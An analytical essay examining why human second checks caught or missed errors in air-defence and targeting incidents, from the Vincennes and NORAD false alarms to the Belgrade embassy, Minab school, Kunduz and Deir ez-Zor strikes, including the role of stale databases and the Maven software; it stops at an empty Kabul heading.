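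Vincennes had a full crew in its combat information centre, the room where a ship's officers direct a battle. It also had Aegis, one of the most advanced air-defence systems of its time, and was in contact with other ships and a regional headquarters. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civil transponder code.

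The crew nevertheless came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military IFF code that Iranian F-14s were thought to use. Fogarty's investigation concluded that the code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the query aimed at the airfield instead of tracking the airliner with it. Someone called out "F-14" on the ship's internal voice circuit, and others who heard it began to interpret what they saw accordingly.

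One crew member checked the schedule of civil flights for the aircraft and found no match. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late. An officer warned the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft. Meanwhile, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, though the recorded data showed it climbing. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

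One later explanation traces the altitude reports to the data link. Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides had given the same airliner different track numbers, and the system merged them under the number from Sides. It then reassigned the number from Vincennes to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the airliner's altitude under its old number could have received that aircraft's altitude instead. If this happened, every person and computer involved may have read a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. Fogarty's investigation put more weight on stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

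*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses as two of its case studies, and argues for paying more attention to how armed forces buy and develop software. That argument fits the reused track number and the broad missile criteria, which people had built into the systems long before the crews had to decide.

The captain told the regional headquarters that a hostile fighter was approaching and that the ship intended to fire. The headquarters agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The headquarters added a level of approval, but its information about the aircraft came from the ship that had misidentified it. The ship broadcast warnings to an "unidentified aircraft" and got no answer. The airliner's crew may not have realised that the warnings were meant for them.

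Sides had different evidence. Its captain, David Carlson, followed the aircraft on the frigate's own sensors, including its radar. He saw it climbing and correctly judged that it was not a threat. He later recalled wondering what Vincennes was doing, then assuming that the crew of a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team must know something that he did not. He had a few minutes to challenge the cruiser's identification before it fired, but did not.

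### The missile-warning false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Second checks have also caught errors that could have killed far more people. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president.

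Someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computer. The scenario was designed to look realistic, and comparing the screens at the different headquarters would only have seemed to confirm the attack. NORAD's duty officers instead checked the data from early-warning satellites and contacted the radar stations, which had detected no missiles. They established in about six minutes that the attack was not real.

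The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at Strategic Air Command, where screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The duty controller called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of an attack on their own screens. The displays at Strategic Air Command cleared and then showed missiles launched from land, and the Pentagon's screens later showed an attack as well. The missile counts changed without any sensible pattern. NORAD's staff checked with the warning sites, which again reported nothing.

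Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD continually sent messages with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles, to show that the links were working. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The alarm came back on 6 June, while NORAD was still running the same equipment to find the fault.

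In 1980, NORAD staff could expose the error by looking at their own screens, because it had arisen after the data left NORAD. In 1979, their screens were wrong too, so they had to check the satellites and radars directly. A second echelon therefore needs to see the data as it was before the error came in. If it sees only the final display, it can catch some errors in a link but none in the computer that feeds the display.

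The nature of the threat also helped duty staff judge whether a warning was real. Missiles from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and those from submarines perhaps ten minutes. Several types of sensor should have detected a large attack, so a lack of detections was strong evidence against one. Few such sensors track a single aircraft near a Patriot battery.

These two cases were among many alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that about 150 false indications in 18 months had been serious enough for the staff to evaluate as a possible attack. Only a handful led to a higher state of alert. That is much better evidence of people catching errors than two famous stories, although it can't show how often people would mistake a real attack for a false alarm, since there were no real attacks.

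Some of the remedies were technical and did not require anyone to become better at recognising a realistic exercise. NORAD moved testing to a separate facility, so that test data could no longer reach the live computer in the same way, and improved the checks for corrupted messages.

### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser was protecting the carrier against missiles and drones from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The crew of one F/A-18 survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The missile fired at the other passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

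The ship had identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles. Like the Tornado, they were approaching a place the air defences were protecting. Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share positions, had both had repeated faults. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). People on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

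The staff could have distrusted a missing IFF reply if they had known that the equipment was unreliable. But the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new team did not know about the fault (The Washington Times, 2025). Telling them about it would have been as useful as another sensor reading.

Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. Until shortly before the shots, the cruiser had reduced radar coverage because its own helicopter was landing, and a radar aircraft overhead had radar problems. Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, so an independent check would have had to come from a source other than IFF, such as the carrier's record of which aircraft had landed.

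At 11:25 p.m. GMT, the strike group's lawyer, who was outside the cruiser, saw friendly symbols on what the ship had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation quoted by Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

Identifying aircraft is not normally a lawyer's job, so this check looks incidental. It came at almost the same time as the first launch, too late to prevent it. Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so even an immediate order might have been too late for the second. The five-minute delay may not have caused the loss, but it was dangerous because the ship had also targeted a third jet, although it did not fire at it.

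Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that investigators placed most of the blame on Gettysburg's commanding officer, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

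The cruiser and the carrier also had little practice working together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, even though it was responsible for the group's air defence. The carrier's staff had information about the returning jets, but the cruiser's crew had had few chances to learn whom to ask.

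Officials told TWZ that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system and started 15 training initiatives. Better software should make friendly aircraft easier to identify. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so it is harder to establish whether someone who sees a friendly symbol will now get an order to stop within seconds.

### Three jets over Kuwait

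Much less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

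*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal, quoting people familiar with initial reports, attributed the F-15E losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The defence publisher Janes called that account uncorroborated. If it is correct, a pilot fired the missiles, and the important checks would be between the pilot and ground controllers rather than between a missile battery and battalion.

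*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026), a Gulf News round-up of such incidents dated 7 December 2026, still gave only CENTCOM's explanation. Another American jet, an F-16, had been lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Neither case yet shows whether a second echelon was missing, silent or wrong.

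### Different data and time to speak

The other cases make it possible to test the idea that a second echelon helps only when it sees different data and has time to speak:

| Case | Did the second echelon have different data? | Was there time to use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably, at battalion | About a minute, with only a relayed radio link | Battery fired |
| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | No sign that battalion used any | Very little | Battalion's order led to the shot |
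| Flight 752, 2020 | Probably, through the flight's clearance | Less than a minute, and the message failed | Operator fired |
| Vincennes, regional headquarters | No, it relied on the ship's report | A few minutes | Headquarters agreed |
| Vincennes, USS Sides | Yes, its own sensors | A few minutes | Sides did not object |
| False alarm, 1979 | Yes, satellites and radar stations | About six minutes | Staff dismissed the alarm |
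| False alarm, 1980 | Yes, NORAD's own screens and sensors | Minutes | Staff dismissed the alarm |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes, friendly symbols on the strike group's display | A minute at most | Order to stop came too late |

In both cases in the table where people stopped the error, they had different data and enough time. Sides had both but did not prevent the attack, so these conditions are not sufficient. Someone also has to treat speaking up as part of the job, and the people about to fire have to take the objection seriously. At NORAD, checking the sensors was the duty staff's job, whereas Carlson, on Sides, was looking at another ship's target and deferred to that ship's better equipment.

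Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, and like other incident reports, these omit most of the errors that someone caught in time. Some officers may also have caught errors using the same data as the battery because they were calmer or more experienced. The cases are therefore stronger evidence that identical data and short deadlines can keep a second echelon from catching errors than that they always will.

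A false classification can also take away the time someone else would need to correct it. In 2003, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board, but it could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. If the computer had labelled the Tornado an unknown aircraft, the crew would not have had this permission to fire and would have had more reason to ask battalion. Because the computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, they had the authority to shoot and a minute to do it.

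## Checking that a target record is still true

A Patriot crew has about a minute to identify a track, but staff planning a strike on a building may have years, because buildings don't move and armed forces can list them as targets long before a war. A building's use can change in that time without anyone updating its database record, so someone has to check before a strike that the record is still true. This step is called revalidation.

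### How a building gets into the database

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and relies on manual entry, according to InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson. The Pentagon plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the replacement is years behind schedule.

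A three-star general or admiral usually approves a strike on a listed building. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another review of the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they normally ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software therefore examines only sites that a person already finds suspicious, and a reviewer without a recent photograph to compare with the old one has little reason to be suspicious.

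Two other steps can catch an old record. First, intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times (2026). The second step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder describes vetting as optional under US doctrine, although a former senior intelligence official considered skipping it before the first day of a campaign unthinkable. But the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

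A mistake in the record can affect every later check. Suppose the database lists a school as a naval building. A specialist places the aim points exactly on the school. A lawyer correctly concludes that a naval building is a lawful target. The people who estimate civilian harm look mainly at the houses nearby. A search of the no-strike list finds nothing unless someone has added the school. Each person has done their job correctly, and the target folder now holds several documents that seem to confirm the record.

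Nobody has published how quickly target records go out of date. If 2 percent of listed buildings changed use each year (an invented figure), 13 percent of the records would be wrong after seven years and 33 percent after twenty. In the mid-2010s, according to InoSMI, some American target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. Starting in 2017, analysts spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets in North Korea.

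A target record can be out of date even if it was reviewed recently. If an analyst confirms an entry in 2025 by looking at a photograph from 2015, the evidence is still ten years old. A commander who sees only the review date could easily believe that someone has checked the building itself.

### Belgrade, May 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. Baker retells the story from *Information Technology and Military Power* by Jon Lindsay, who served as a US Navy intelligence officer in that war.

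NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded 2,000 targets. This was the only one the CIA nominated during the war. Its analysts had the target's street address but no coordinates, so they tried to work out the location from three outdated maps. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that they had inferred it from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets. That method might help a soldier on foot, who can read the sign on the door, but a guided bomb goes to whatever coordinates it receives.

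The embassy had moved to its new site in 1996. The State Department knew this, but the military's facilities database did not contain the new address, so checking the coordinates against a list of protected places could not reveal the mistake. Comparing three maps didn't help either, because none of them showed the embassy at its new site.

Several reviews of the target also missed the error, because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this "circular reporting". For example, one office might estimate a position, a second might label a satellite photograph with it, and a third might cite the photograph as confirmation. The folder would contain three documents based on one guess. In Lindsay's words, such documents "created the illusion of multiple validations". According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The target's PowerPoint slide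 made it look as well vetted as the hundreds that NATO had struck without incident.

Lindsay found the same problem when he later studied special operations targeting in Iraq. Once a target was on a slide, people found it harder to question the assumptions behind it, and the staff had more ways to develop a target than to check the quality of that work.

On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters to express doubts. Headquarters asked specifically about collateral damage, meaning harm to people and property other than the target. The analyst could not put a concern into words, and the strike went ahead.

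The analyst seems to have doubted that this was the right building, but a question about damage around the target would not have revealed that doubt. It would have been more useful to ask how the building had been identified, because the answer was an estimate from street numbers. The analyst did reach headquarters, so the failure was in how headquarters handled the doubt. But the analyst apparently didn't know that the building was an embassy, and headquarters would have had to delay an approved strike because of a vague worry.

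Tenet also blamed the databases, telling Congress that maintaining them was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered in recent years because the agency's staff was spread thin. Better maintenance would probably have helped, because a correct entry for the embassy could have exposed the wrong coordinates even if nobody had questioned how the analysts found them.

### Minab, February 2026

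On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base that American forces were attacking that morning. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children after bombs fell on Tehran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press. A father whose two sons died in the strike told The Washington Post that he was waiting for them at the front door when the missile hit.

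On 11 March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which was directing the war, had created the coordinates using outdated DIA data that labelled the school a military target. The coordinates in Minab apparently matched the building in the record, but the description was about ten years out of date, whereas in Belgrade the analysts had picked the wrong building.

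The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance to the school, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three new public entrances, a marked sports field and walls newly painted blue and pink. In an image from December 2025, CNN saw dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard.

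Accounts differ on how easy these changes were to notice. Albergotti calls them subtle, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. But the school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An analyst who searched online for the location could have found the school without interpreting a satellite image.

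The sources also disagree about the record. One person told The Washington Post that the record identified the building as a factory and that the building was an approved target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. The New York Times's account of a wrong label fits the later reporting better, but the Pentagon has not published the record.

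The reasons nobody had corrected the entry are clearer. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The Washington Post's sources thought either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the entry, and one said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

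### The analyst's note of 2019

Manson reported in Bloomberg in June 2026, in an article translated by InoSMI, that an American analyst had recognised the school and recorded the change in 2019, years before the strike. But the analyst's digital tool was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. At least two tools for recording observations about imagery had never been connected to it.

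The New York Times reported that an analyst had noticed the school and told one person. A US official later told AP, in July, that word of the discovery had not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that target developers did not know the building was a school.

After 2019, people reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database, according to InoSMI. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defense secretary on 24 July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review must follow. He wanted answers by 14 August.

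None of these accounts describes what the later reviewers looked at. According to InoSMI, the New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images. If so, the images were from about 2019, when the school already had its fence, entrances and sports field. They could therefore have revealed the error, unless they were too poor in quality. The reviewers may have expected to see a naval base and only checked that the buildings were still there.

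The analyst's note was especially valuable because reviewers who read it would have known what to look for, while a newer photograph would have given them another chance to notice the school. To use the note, the staff needed a link between the two systems and a rule requiring someone to resolve the disagreement before the building could stay on the target list.

Without such a rule, a target developer using connected databases could still have seen "naval facility" in the official record and "school" in a note, and trusted the official record. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. In the unpublished text, according to InoSMI, it calls for everyone involved to share standardised target intelligence instead of relying on local databases, but acknowledges that there is still no single system for doing so.

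### Warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had received warnings before the Minab school strike that the intelligence about targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (summarised by Common Dreams the same day). Three sources described the warnings, and two said commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they did not want to delay the target lists at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, and analysts could not update all the information in time.

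If these sources are right, the software could not identify the building as a school, but it warned people that their information might be old. The people it warned had the authority to hold the target and approved it anyway. The sources were anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

The alerts may have been easy to dismiss because most old records are probably still correct. Suppose 1,000 target records are seven years old and 2 percent of buildings change use each year, as in the earlier example. About 132 records would be wrong. If one in 20 of those buildings had become a school, clinic or other protected place, the list would include about seven such places. An alert would be justified for all 1,000 records, but fewer than 1 percent of the alerts would concern a protected place. Someone who had seen hundreds of alerts that revealed no problem might well stop reading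 them.

Seven protected places on a list of 1,000 are still a strong reason to check it. If comparing a record with a recent photograph and a public map took an hour, 25 people could check them all in one 40-hour week, which is about 150 hours of work for each protected place. Fully updating a record takes much longer, as the effort on North Korea showed, but a strike planner may only need to know whether the building still has a military use.

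In a letter of 13 July, two dozen Democratic senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war (U.S. Senate, 2026). They treated the reports as unconfirmed but asked whether the department has enough targeting staff and training. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, similarly described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

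### What staff expected Maven to catch

According to an American news report of 19 September, summarised in CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI led to the strike. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven, the software they used to plan strikes, to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

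Both statements could be true. An officer might have assumed that a program with access to so many sources would detect conflicts between them, while nobody had asked the company to build that function. In that case, the staff relied on a check that did not exist. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had warned of this kind of misplaced trust.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's July report. If the platform was already warning users about old data, it is unclear from the available reports why others expected a warning and did not get one. They may have used different parts of the system, or expected Maven to find specific contradictions as well as show a record's age.

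Earlier reporting had mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who built and checked the target lists. Baker made the same argument about Claude, the Anthropic model that many people had suspected. Claude helped analysts search and summarise reports in Maven, whose main detection software was older and separate. The Washington Post did report that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, but a former senior defense official told the paper that the school building had probably been on a list for much longer.

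People had labeled the school a naval building, and that label seems to have stayed in the database for at least ten years, longer than Maven has existed. None of these sources reports that an AI model misidentified the school. Software may still have made the strike more likely by helping staff process so many targets so quickly, or by leading them to believe that the record had already been checked. Lawfare argues that AI lets bad data produce bad results faster and at a larger scale.

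Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this error, because it can take in far more information than the people who did the work. That is plausible for a program set up to compare each target with public maps, websites and recent images. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope for such a program, with people reviewing whatever it flags. A program that reads only the official database would have found the site listed as a naval facility, as the staff did.

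### The death toll and the unpublished findings

Sources still disagree on how many people died. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, according to CNN in March, but AP gives 168 as state media's total. Some reports may have counted the teachers twice. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, and the senators' letter gave at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children.

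The most detailed count comes from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian casualties. AP reported in July that Airwars had identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 children and 34 adults, and put the total between 157 and 168. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported 156 dead, including 120 children.

The investigation has taken much longer than its first results suggested. Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to CCTV, but President Trump said on 24 June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an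 end". But in July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official who said it was still going on. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

Central Command also held back a check that could have helped while the war continued. After a strike, analysts assess the damage in up to three phases. The first two, which establish whether the strike hit and damaged its target, were complete within a week. In the third, usually the DIA's job, analysts review all relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this phase by early July. Cohen's sources said Central Command had also allowed only a handful of officers to know what investigators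 learned from interviews.

A US official told Cohen instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time. American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month, and target developers needed to know quickly which other records might have the same fault, though investigators may have good reasons to protect witnesses' statements. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", regardless of whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

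### Missing people, missing routes and ignored warnings

The failures in Belgrade and Minab had different causes, and adding a person to the chain would have addressed only some of those causes. The judgements about Minab are provisional because they rest mostly on anonymous sources.

| Step | What went wrong | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade: locating the arms agency | Analysts inferred the position from street numbers | Unsuitable method |
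| Belgrade: the embassy's new address | State Department knew it, but the military database lacked it | Knowledge had no route |
| Belgrade: target reviews | Each review relied on the previous one | Shared error |
| Belgrade: the analyst's call | Headquarters asked about collateral damage | Doubt arrived, but nobody acted on it |
| Minab: keeping the record up to date | Nobody corrected it after the school separated from the base | Probably too few people for a low-priority target |
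| Minab: the 2019 note | It stayed in an unconnected tool | Knowledge had no route |
| Minab: warnings about old data | Commanders approved the targets anyway | Working alert overridden |
| Minab: finding contradictions in the data | Some staff expected Maven to do it | No one clearly responsible |

The no-strike list is harder to classify. Wes Bryant worked at the Pentagon office that was updating the list until the administration cut the office's staff. He told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The cuts removed people who might have added the school, but the backlog already existed. AP doesn't report whether the office would have reached Minab in its updates before the war.

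There is no evidence that Maven replaced someone who would have recognised the school. People had reviewed the site repeatedly since 2019 and left it on the list, so another reader of the same record would probably have approved it too. A slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at the building again or find the analyst's note. Commanders had weeks to prepare and alerts on their screens, so they could have ordered that work before the war began.

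## Delay, doubt and the authority to stop a strike

Kevin Baker argued in The Guardian in March 2026 that the time military reformers wanted to eliminate was when people could reread a record, ask where a coordinate came from or tell a superior that something looked wrong. In his view, the reformers misunderstood this time when they called it latency, meaning delay that serves no purpose. If an army cuts it from an hour to a minute, people lose most of those opportunities to check or object, even if the army keeps every official approval.

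Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, describe AI as the latest in a long series of technologies that armed forces have used to gain speed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that many analysts expect more errors as people get less time to review targets that AI suggests. That expectation is reasonable, but time alone can't be enough to catch errors, since commanders had weeks to check their targets before the Minab strike.

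### British-led shifts in the 2003 war

Baker's main evidence is a 2005 study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force officer, of time-sensitive targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some RAF officers in the American-run air operations centre led shifts that handled these urgent targets. The British-led shifts worked more slowly than the American-led ones and made fewer mistakes.

The comparison can't rest on many cases. If British-led shifts handled half of the campaign's 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, they handled 78. If 2 percent of missions went badly wrong no matter who was in charge, there would still be a 21 percent chance of no serious mistake in 78 missions. A perfect record over that many missions would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 4 percent. The comparison would be stronger if the same shifts also handled the more numerous missions against other mobile or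 important targets.

British officers worked more slowly, but they also had more restrictive rules of engagement and accepted less risk to civilians. Stricter rules can reduce mistakes without anyone catching one, because officers reject more of the doubtful targets. They also take time to apply, since someone has to gather the evidence they require. The slower pace may therefore have been a result of the stricter rules rather than the reason for the better record. Separating the effects of pace and rules would have required some shifts that worked slowly under American rules or quickly under British ones. The number of strikes also matters, because a shift that strikes half as often should make about half as many mistakes.

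A slower shift also loses some valid targets, as does a chain of reviewers with vetoes. Critics of the earlier campaign in Afghanistan complained that new layers of headquarters had made American forces too slow to hit targets before they moved.

More speed would have gained little in strikes on Iraqi leaders, however. Human Rights Watch reported in December 2003 that all 50 acknowledged air strikes on them had failed to kill the intended person, though they killed dozens of civilians. American forces often located these leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. On 7 April 2003, a bomber attacked a site in Baghdad less than an hour after a report that Saddam Hussein was there. He survived, and Human Rights Watch estimated that 18 civilians died.

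Fyfe's comparison therefore only partly supports Baker's argument. It is evidence that a slower, stricter shift can make fewer mistakes, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra time.

### Kunduz, October 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew was supporting American special forces and their Afghan partners, and meant to attack a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the investigation found that at least 30 people were killed, and that MSF later raised its count to 42.

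MSF had given the Kunduz hospital's correct coordinates to several American officials, most recently on 29 September, four days before the attack. According to CENTCOM, the location was also correctly entered on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to that record. This differs from Belgrade and Minab, where the official records were wrong or incomplete.

General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, gave the reasons when he presented the findings that November. The crew had taken off early to answer an urgent call, without its usual briefing or the no-strike information. Equipment on the aircraft then failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages.

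The gunship's crew moved several miles away because it thought a missile was targeting the aircraft. From there, the coordinates of the intended building led the sensors to an open field. The crew searched nearby for a building that fitted the ground force's description and found the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original position, the same coordinates correctly led the sensors to the Taliban-held building, which gave the crew a chance to catch the mistake. But after more discussion with the ground force, the crew aimed at the hospital again because the hospital matched the description. The ground commander could not see either building, so asking him again gave the crew no independent check.

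About a minute before firing, the crew told its headquarters at Bagram air base that it was about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the same coordinates on the no-strike list, but nobody noticed the match. In this part of the chain, automation could have added a check that people failed to perform. A program could have compared the two positions almost instantly, without delaying the mission.

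The gunship started firing at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told American officials that the hospital was under attack. With fighting all around the city, the officials did not know at first who was attacking it. The message passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground understood that the gunship was responsible. According to CENTCOM, the commander stopped the attack at about 2:38, 19 minutes after the first warning. If MSF had been able to reach someone in direct contact with the crew, the attack might have lasted 11 minutes instead of 30.

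Campbell gave a different account of the ending. He said that headquarters and the special forces commander recognised the mistake at 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. If that is right, MSF's warnings did not shorten the attack. In both accounts, people who knew what was happening had no quick way to reach the people firing.

### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

On 17 September 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft took part in an attack on a camp near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, that the coalition mistook for an Islamic State (ISIS) camp. The fighters there sided with the Syrian government, and at least 15 died, according to Airwars (2016). Surveillance had begun the day before, so the coalition had much longer to notice its mistake than the crew over Kunduz.

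The mistake began when analysts wrongly labelled a single vehicle as ISIS. They followed it to the camp, where people treated it "with deference", and concluded from this that the whole camp was ISIS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. The deference may have been real, but it was evidence that the camp was ISIS only if the analysts had labelled the vehicle correctly.

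At least two people raised something that did not fit. According to Airwars, one analyst put a doubt in writing, and the people planning the strike ignored it. Someone else called out a possible flag, and nobody acknowledged it. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the American investigation, later said that the fighters had no identifying flags, insignia or uniforms. There may therefore have been no flag, but answering the call would have required someone to look at the image again.

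Coe blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He said this had led people to fail "to notice or voice contradictory information", according to the Washington Examiner's *Probe faults ‘confirmation bias’ for mistaken US and coalition bombing*. The analyst who put a doubt in writing had noticed and voiced such information, but nobody had to answer that doubt before the aircraft could attack.

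The coalition's planning for the strike may have made that responsibility unclear, because it combined deliberate targeting, which takes days or weeks, with the faster process for targets that appear suddenly. Coe recommended reviewing this mixture, according to Air University's *US Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation*. The planners could assume that the people watching live video would settle any doubts, while those people assumed that the planners already had.

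The Russian military, which was supporting the Syrian government, could have corrected the mistake before the attack. The coalition called the Russians beforehand on a hotline meant to prevent accidents between the two forces. But the American operator gave the wrong location, so the Russians had no clear reason to object.

After the bombing started, a Russian officer called back. According to *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), a colonel answered, but the caller waited for the usual American contact instead of passing on the warning. About half of the coalition's strikes happened during this 27-minute delay, according to DW's *Errors behind US-led coalition strikes on Syrian forces*. The coalition stopped once the warning got through.

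The hotline both failed and helped. Coe pointed out that the Russians could call back only because the coalition had told them about the strike. The caller had the right information and a senior officer on the line, so a simple rule to give urgent warnings to whoever answers might have ended the attack almost half an hour earlier.

### Kabul, August 2021

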